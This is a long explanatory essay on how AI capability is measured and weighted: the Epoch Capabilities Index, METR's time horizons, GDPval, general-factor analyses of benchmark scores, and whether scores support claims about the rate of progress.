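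Suppose model J has taken only an easy benchmark and model L only a hard one, and each scores 50%. Model K has taken both, and scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, then by the equation, K's ability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore about 28 points more difficult, so L is about 28 points more able than J.

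This comparison assumes that K's scores on both benchmarks reflect its ability. If K's developer had trained it on the easy benchmark's questions, and it would otherwise have scored 60%, the true gap between J and L would be only 18 points. In practice many models link the benchmarks, so a misleading score from any one of them distorts the results less. Because of these links, new results for one model can also slightly change the ECI of others whose own scores haven't changed. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It publishes a range of plausible values for every other model.

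### Where the ECI's weights come from

Some benchmarks still influence a model's ECI more than others. If *s* is the model's expected score on a benchmark and σ is how noisy that benchmark's results are, the benchmark's influence is roughly proportional to

α² × *s*(1 − *s*) / σ²

A benchmark with a steep slope has more influence on a model's ECI because a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score. With the same expected score and noise, ARC-AGI would have nearly seven times the influence of WeirdML. The middle term is largest when the model is expected to score 50%, and is a fifth as large at 95%. Benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for a model therefore have little effect on its ECI.

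These weights depend on how much a benchmark reveals about the ability that all the benchmarks share, not on how useful the skill is. If scores on a translation benchmark were barely correlated with scores on the others, the method would fit that benchmark with a shallow slope or a lot of noise, and it would hardly affect the ECI, even if translation was all a user needed. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

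People still choose which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI looks for ones that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If it added ten more mathematics benchmarks, the shared ability would move closer to mathematical ability. Its method also requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out leaderboards that rate models by users' votes, and with them most of the evidence about which answers people like.

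Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, but used one for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. Two models with the same ECI can therefore be good at different things.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long a model can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

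To calculate a horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of known length and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

In this formula, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how fast success falls with each doubling of *t*. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but it uses human working time as the measure of difficulty instead of an estimate based on other AI models' scores.

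The 50% threshold is a choice, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports horizons at 80%. The threshold can decide which of two models is ahead. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β (the slope of its fitted success curve) of 0.7, and another has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a β of 1.4. The first is ahead at 50%, but the second is ahead at 80% because its success rate rises faster as tasks get shorter.

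| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Model with β = 0.7 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Model with β = 1.4 | 3 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes |

Someone who can easily check the results and discard failures might prefer the model that leads at 50%. Someone who has to rely on unchecked work would want the model that leads at 80%, and would probably want a threshold far above that. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

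A time horizon is read from a curve fitted to results on tasks of different lengths, so its weights work differently from those of the Intelligence Index, which is an average. Fifty more easy questions would raise a plain average, whereas fifty more ten-minute tasks should make a time horizon more precise without raising or lowering it, if the model's results follow the curve. The horizon does depend on the kind of task. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

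The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and they don't involve working with other people. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

### Human working time as a yardstick

METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. These people are new to the project, so METR compares them with a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the software would often be faster.

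ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because slow workers are more likely to give up, and leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 4 hours could then be from under 2 hours to about 9. These changes affected the rate at which horizons double much less.

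The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR's curve assumes.

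### The extended task suite

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at so many tasks that METR could not measure their time horizons well. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. Even with the larger suite, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) was imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks were estimated rather than measured. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

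METR's next update appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

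Some of the tasks require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check each answer, but they have no such check for choosing a good research question. A horizon calculated only from tasks that a program can check may therefore overstate models' progress in research as a whole.

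Paying several people to complete a task costs more when the task is longer, so evaluators are more likely to estimate human times for long tasks than to measure them. The human times are therefore least certain for the tasks that best distinguish the newest models.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval uses economic statistics to choose its tasks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those where at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

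Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but gives each one the same number of tasks, so an occupation whose workers earn $200 billion a year counts as much as one whose workers earn $20 billion. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying the time it takes by the typical hourly wage, but their main result is a win rate. Graders made nine comparisons for every model on each published task, so a $50 task had the same influence as a $5,000 one. Estimating what share of the wage bill AI can earn would require reweighting the results.

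The graders, who work in the relevant occupation, compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. This lets the test cover qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as style and layout, but each grader decides how much those qualities matter compared with accuracy. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the professionals on 47.6% of tasks. Graders who cared only about correct calculations might have put GPT-5 ahead.

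Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, so some of the results depend on who did the grading. Like a majority comparison, a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, so an ugly table and a dangerous error can each count as one loss.

### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that require talking to other people, handling confidential personal data or using a company's own software. It also gives models all the information they need at the start, whereas people at work often have to find out what the problem is first. Because it covers only sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, it excludes every occupation in smaller sectors such as farming, which contributes about 1%.

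*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, describes 83 additional tasks. They add 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, and typically take an expert 4 hours, compared with 2.3 for GDPval's tasks. The new tasks are not a GDP-weighted sample, so including them widens coverage but moves it further from GDPval's original economic principle.

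Choosing occupations by total wages assumes that work matters in proportion to what employers pay for it. Suppose a school pays a tutor $30 an hour to teach a child fractions, and a parent teaches another child the same lesson at home. The children may learn equally well, but only the tutor's hour counts toward the total wages used to select occupations for GDPval. The choice of sectors has the same bias because it is based on contribution to GDP, which leaves out most unpaid housework and care.

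A model's progress on GDPval can still be useful to people doing unpaid work. A model that gets better at preparing a tutor's lessons will probably help the parent too. The gap is more serious for unpaid work, such as keeping track of an elderly relative's medicines and appointments, that has no close equivalent in a well-paid digital job. A model could get worse at helping with that work while its GDPval score went up.

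Wages also affect how paid jobs compare with one another. An occupation with 10,000 workers on $100,000 a year has the same total wages as one with 40,000 workers on $25,000, but the lower-paid job would come well ahead if we ranked occupations by number of workers. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to see the economic effects of AI before they appeared in employment figures. Total wages are a reasonable choice for that purpose, but a weaker basis for saying whose work AI has made easier.

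### How far behind are open-weight models?

To estimate how soon anyone will be able to download the abilities of today's best closed models, people often ask how many months behind open-weight models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to put the gap at about three months on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a gap about twice as long, but only for cybersecurity.

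Both estimates could be right. None of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index is specifically about cybersecurity, so an open-weight model can come close to the leaders on the index and still be well behind them at finding security flaws. Epoch AI publishes a separate ECI for cybersecurity, which includes many benchmarks that its general ECI leaves out.

The answer also depends on which models count as open. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released it for download. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. Counting Kimi as downloadable, as Raschka's December calculation does, reduces the gap to 12 points. Releasing the model therefore closed more than half of the gap without making the model any more capable.

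A gap in points also has to be converted into months, usually by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. A 12-point gap would be a lag of three months if the best closed models had been gaining 4 points a month, or six months if they had been gaining 2.

Open-weight models may lag further behind the leaders than the scores show. Epoch AI reports some evidence that their developers train more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the models look closer to the leaders than they are in ordinary use. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers could check by trying both open and closed models on its own work. A government worried about cyberattacks has more reason to use the cybersecurity estimate, and to count only the models that attackers can already download.

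## Do AI abilities rise together, so that the weights hardly matter?

The measures in the previous section take their weights from different sources, but they mostly show recent models well ahead of those from a few years ago. Defenders of a single number say this is because systems that do well on one task usually do well on the others, so almost any sensible weights will put them in nearly the same order. If so, people who disagree about what matters could still agree about which systems are better.

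### The equal-weights result

In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that if many test scores are positively correlated, totals computed with different positive weights will usually be highly correlated with each other. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together.

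In a simple case, scores on every task are equally spread out, every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, and each set of weights adds up to 1. If one evaluator uses weights *a* and another uses weights *b*, the correlation between their totals is

(*r* + (1 − *r*) × Σ*ab*) / √[(*r* + (1 − *r*) × Σ*a*²) × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × Σ*b*²)]

where each sum runs over all the tasks. When *r* is close to 1, so is the whole expression, whatever the weights.

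Suppose a software company gives coding a weight of 0.8 and medical advice and translation 0.1 each, while the clinic from the first section gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The last column shows how often the company and the clinic would disagree about which of two randomly chosen systems is better, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between tasks | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs they rank in opposite orders |
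|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 13% |

The weights matter even less when there are more tasks. Suppose there are thirty, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two. One evaluator weights the first fifteen tasks three times as heavily as the rest, and another does the reverse. Their totals have a correlation of 0.996, and they rank only about 3% of pairs of systems differently.

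*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) proved a similar result for predicting an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several scores. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. Wainer showed that equal weights are almost as accurate on those cases and hold up better on new ones, because the best-fitting weights partly reflect chance patterns in the old data. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes gave evidence that even equal or intuitively chosen weights predict better than experts' unaided judgement.

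These results require positive weights, so they don't cover skills that society doesn't want AI systems to have, such as writing fraudulent emails. If that skill rises along with the useful ones, an evaluator who gives it a large negative weight may conclude that a system has got worse when others think it has improved. The results also describe a whole population of systems, so they can't show which of two particular systems is better. Whether the new system in the first section is better overall still depends on the weights, even if scores are closely correlated among other systems.

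### The general factor in human testing

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, or general intelligence. Factor analysis is a method for estimating such latent abilities from the correlations between tests. In its simplest form,

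score = (loading × general ability) + remainder

The loading is how strongly a test depends on the general ability, and the remainder is everything else, including skills specific to that test and measurement error. If ability and scores all have the same variance, or spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The general ability's share of the variance in the scores is the average of the squared loadings, which is 65% here.

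Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations, and add more factors if one does not fit well. They often use a rule called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than expected from random data of the same size. Principal component analysis is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance, but it does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each.

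Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. When psychologists build sets of tests independently, the general factors from each set correlate above 0.95, so the exact choice and weighting of tests makes little difference to how people rank.

Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different tests are correlated. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores are correlated because different tests draw on some of the same ones. Another theory is that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. The dispute doesn't matter for ranking people on tests like these, but it does matter for predicting scores on a new test, because a single general ability would help with every task, while overlapping abilities would help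 only with tasks that share them.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Scores on different AI benchmarks show even stronger positive correlations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were similar to one another, which may have inflated its share of the variance.

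Studies of later models have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The study treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, since it suggests that many of them measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

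The general scale also predicts METR's time horizons, which are measured in a different way. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating an early version of the ECI to the logarithm of the time horizons for about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the typical benchmark among the 18 with enough data.

Most studies also find something beyond the general factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used the known scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks to predict missing ones, and predictions were most accurate with two components. One ordered models by overall capability, and the other separated benchmarks by subject. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance. A second, of borderline significance, was high for models that were good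 at multi-step tasks but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The number of factors found depends on the sample. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that earlier studies had found one, three or eight, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors. The number also depends on how finely researchers divide the scores. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, and found that the second component accounted for 26% of the variance in scores averaged by category but only 5% in individual answers. Averaging scores may therefore exaggerate the importance of secondary abilities.

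### The influence of size and release date

Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children are better at both. The correlation would be weaker within a single class. AI models may resemble the whole school, ranging from small, old models to large, new ones.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this with 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns estimated how each task's score rises with model size, measured in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He then recalculated the correlations using only the score differences that size did not explain. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for release date with 19 models, and Zhu did so with 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting.

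| Study | Adjustment | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Size and date account for part of the pattern, but much of it remains. Zhu's sample is too small to measure well how far the general factor's share drops after adjusting for them, and the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share before adjustment was higher, at about 90%, and the drop was larger, at 24 points.

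Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor in his data is mostly a stand-in for model size, but his evidence is mixed. Size explained slightly under half of the variation in the factor. In a different analysis, which assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding size to that analysis barely changed the shares (41%, 36% and 14%), so the split seems to come from the assumed curve rather than from accounting for size.

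Defenders can also object to the adjustment itself. Later and larger models may do better on many tasks because they really are more capable, just as ten-year-olds read better than six-year-olds. Zhu accepts that the part of the scores linked to release date contains real progress. Whether to remove that part depends on the question. It is relevant to whether AI has improved since 2023, but knowing that two models released in the same month are both better than their predecessors doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

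### Correlations at the frontier

The weights matter more among the leading models, because those models differ less in general ability. Suppose each task score is a model's general ability plus a separate strength or weakness on that task. Suppose also that, across all models, general ability has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 and the task-specific part has one of 1. The correlation between tasks is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5 among the leading models, and the task-specific part still has one of 1, the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The software company and the clinic, which disagreed on 13% of pairs across all models, disagree on a third of pairs in this group.

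Published correlations come mostly from broad samples of models. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. The close match between the ECI and time horizons is therefore better evidence about progress over several years than about the ranking of this year's models.

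*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that almost any competent measure would pass the checks it applies to its own capability scale. The scale's rank correlation with the ECI is 0.93 across 504 models, but its rank correlation with release date is also high, at 0.88. Its estimates are most precise for the best models, because developers and leaderboards test those on more benchmarks. That precision helps only if one number is the right thing to estimate, and the paper says its data don't settle whether capability has one dimension or several.

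There is little direct evidence about leading models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the top five models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so that benchmark could hardly separate them. Among nine leading models, however, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on HLE, a broader set of expert questions. This supports the single-number view, though with only nine models the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.54. Both tests also consist of difficult academic questions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well either predicts coding or office work.

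The previous section's reweighting of the Intelligence Index is consistent with this. It was about enough to swap the top two models, but it would not have ranked either of them below a model from 2023.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

A general factor makes it easier to rank models but harder to say what any one benchmark measures. Psychologists check a test's construct validity partly by comparing it with other tests. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with those of tests of different things. If a mathematics benchmark ranks models in the same order as a history quiz, its scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

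In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these two checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on all 56, excluded eight benchmarks that could not separate the models or had formatting problems, and compared the models' rankings on the rest.

Capability benchmarks mostly agreed regardless of subject. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often correlated as closely with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind, as defenders of a single overall score would predict. Summarisation was an exception. But some of the agreement came from the benchmarks' format. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Two multiple-choice tests may therefore rank models similarly partly because some models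 handle multiple choice better.

Safety benchmarks correlated much less with one another. Those meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues say a concept such as bias may have several separate parts, so they don't take the low correlations as proof of bad design. With correlations this low, a composite safety score can change a great deal with the weights.

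The clearest case is refusal, where models that did better on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks for not refusing harmless ones. Suppose the correlation between these two measures were −0.6. If one evaluator gave the first measure three quarters of the weight and the second a quarter, and another evaluator did the opposite, their overall scores would have a correlation of zero. If the correlation between the two measures were 0.8 instead, the correlation between the overall scores would be 0.95.

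*Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier study, found a different problem with safety benchmarks. Scores on many of them correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The study added that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good.

Desai and colleagues found the same link for some concepts and traced it to particular questions. Companies often report accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, as their only bias result for a new model. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with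 other bias benchmarks, so a higher score may mean only that a model reasons better. The 2026 study also found that many safety benchmarks correlate only weakly with one another, which is a reason not to treat the differences in safety scores that capability doesn't explain as a single quantity called safety.

### Do economic benchmarks add anything?

Zhu applied two tests to benchmarks of paid work and got opposite results. The data covered 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. Four were economic, including GDPval, and 96 model configurations had scores on all 12.

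After the adjustment for release date, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. Zhu could separate the economic benchmarks by forcing the analysis to produce three factors, but no standard rule justified that many.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Their plain average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well, the plain average predicted better than the three factors.

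Both results can be right. With only 96 configurations, random data can produce quite a large second factor, so a real one has to be even larger to stand out from chance. A small gain in prediction is easier to detect. The gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, since three factors improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks too. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to help predict it.

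The 77% matters more for the weights than the disagreement between the tests does. An employer can predict most of the variation in models' GDPval scores from a plain average of other benchmarks. Some of the remaining 23% is noise, but some is likely to matter when choosing between two models with similar averages. Zhu recommends publishing the separate scores as well as the index.

Changing which benchmarks are counted can leave the ranking of models almost the same but still change the measured speed of progress. Zhu cites a price index for AI built from benchmark scores. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the order of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it shifted the index's yearly rate of change by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6.

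### Will abilities keep rising together?

The case for ignoring weights relies on past correlations holding for future models and untested tasks. Epoch AI describes two explanations for these correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either world. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

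Changes in training could alter the pattern. Krakauer found that, across four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next group, and 64% for models released from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The last group has only four models, too few to establish a decline.

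He also removed the general component from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. Their average of −0.24 is weak evidence for this. His general component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and what is left after subtracting an average must add up to about zero, so the remaining correlations would average about −0.25 even if no model specialised. The pattern within them is more informative, since advanced mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with short programming tasks.

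Desai and colleagues divided their models into those released before and after October 2024, and their main findings held in both groups, which offers defenders some reassurance. Zhu's data are more recent, and every pair of benchmarks in them correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

The choice of benchmarks may also make abilities look more unified than they are. A test on which models never improve is of little use for tracking progress, so it is less likely to become standard. Researchers also need tasks they can score easily. This tends to exclude work that requires judgement, such as designing new evaluations, which METR found models were weak at.

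The general factor also describes differences among AI models, not between models and people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to put models and people on one scale, but some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI. No single level of difficulty fits such a task, so the paper extended the index to four dimensions. The weights therefore still matter in a claim that AI has overtaken people, even though abilities correlate strongly among models.

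Defenders can also argue that abilities would keep rising together even if no deeper common ability linked them. Epoch AI points out that developers with enough money, data and computing power can keep raising every benchmark at once. The pattern would then last for as long as the investment continued, although an ability that nobody paid to improve might be left behind. To test for a deeper common ability, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual task that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

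## Do scores show how much a system has improved, or only which one is better?

When scores on different tests rise together, people with different priorities can often agree that one system is better than another, but they may have no way to tell how much better. Claims that AI progress has sped up or slowed down, or that a new model is a big jump, compare the sizes of improvements, but most test scores reliably show only how systems rank.

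### Order and distance

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. Second place is better than third, but the two runners could have finished a second or an hour apart. Finishing times form an interval scale, because a minute is the same length anywhere in the race.

Suppose three yearly versions of a system score 10, 20 and 30, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, so progress seems to speed up, while taking their square roots gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, so it seems to slow down. All three sets put the versions in the same order. If the scores record only order, no set is more correct than the others, and there is no answer to whether progress sped up. On an interval scale, the only changes allowed are multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes never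 alter the ratio of one gap to another.

Saying that one AI system is improving twice as fast as another compares differences in score, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. Saying that one system is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero. Celsius is an interval scale without a true zero, so one room can warm twice as fast as another, but a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C.

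### Different scales for the same systems

Suppose one system's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and another's rises from 90% to 95%. The first gain is twice as large in percentage points. But statisticians often measure such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5 for the first system and from 9 to 19 for the second, so the log-odds rise by 0.41 and 0.75, which makes the second gain nearly twice as large. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in effect uses log-odds, since it fits an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the first gain would equal about 4 ECI points and the second about 7.5.

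Whether a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is a bigger improvement than a rise from 90% to 95% depends on what the user needs. A company that handles 1,000 requests a day and pays the same amount to fix each mistake avoids 100 mistakes a day with the first rise and 50 with the second, so percentage points match its costs. For someone who cares how long a system works between mistakes, the second rise is bigger, because the average gap grows from 10 answers to 20, compared with 2 to 2.5 for the first.

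The choice of scale can also determine whether progress appears to be speeding up. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, each step is equally likely to go right, and the system cannot repair a mistake. The chance of finishing is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Version | Accuracy per step | Log-odds per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 35% |
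| Year 2 | 95% | 2.94 | 60% |
| Year 3 | 99% | 4.60 | 90% |

Accuracy per step rises by 5 points and then by 4, so progress seems to slow slightly, but success on the whole task rises by 25 points and then by about 31, so it seems to speed up. Measured in log-odds, the later gain in accuracy per step is more than twice the earlier one.

### Sudden abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and the change could not be predicted from the small models' scores. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the choice of metric can produce such jumps in scores. The ten-step task shows how this can happen when accuracy per step rises by the same amount each time.

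| Accuracy per step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the model at 60% would probably complete none. Someone looking only at completed tasks would see no change for a long time and then a sudden rise, even though each step had been getting steadily more reliable.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. When they gave credit only for completely correct answers, arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they instead counted how many symbols in each answer were wrong, larger models did steadily better. By adding more test questions, they also found that the smaller models sometimes answered correctly, but too rarely for the original test to detect.

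The jump is still real for a user. Someone who needs all ten steps gets almost nothing from the model at 70% and a good deal from the one at 90%. The argument also shows only that a metric can create a jump, so some abilities may still arrive abruptly. A smooth curve can hide abrupt changes. The discussion in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* includes the suggestion that models' average success at predicting text improves smoothly because it combines hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. If so, the average would do little to predict when any one ability will arrive.

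### Does AI capability have a vertical axis?

In 2026, several critics of charts of AI progress argued that nobody knows what to put on the vertical axis. A degree of temperature means the same thing everywhere on the scale, but charts of capability have only scores that tend to rise as capability rises. The same gain in capability could raise the score a lot in one part of the range and very little in another. For example, a benchmark may have many questions at one level of difficulty, where a small improvement in a model raises its score sharply, and almost none at the next level.

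The ECI looks like a better candidate because it estimates ability from many benchmarks together. But the size of the gaps between its scores depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes relates ability to benchmark results. With the logistic curve, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts as 1.84 times as much improvement as going from 50% to 60%. With an S-curve based on the bell curve, which many statisticians use for the same purpose, it counts as 1.43 times as much. The two curves are so similar in shape that test results often can't show which one fits better. Switching curves would hardly affect the ranking of models or a broad trend over several years, but it might affect a modest change in the rate of progress.

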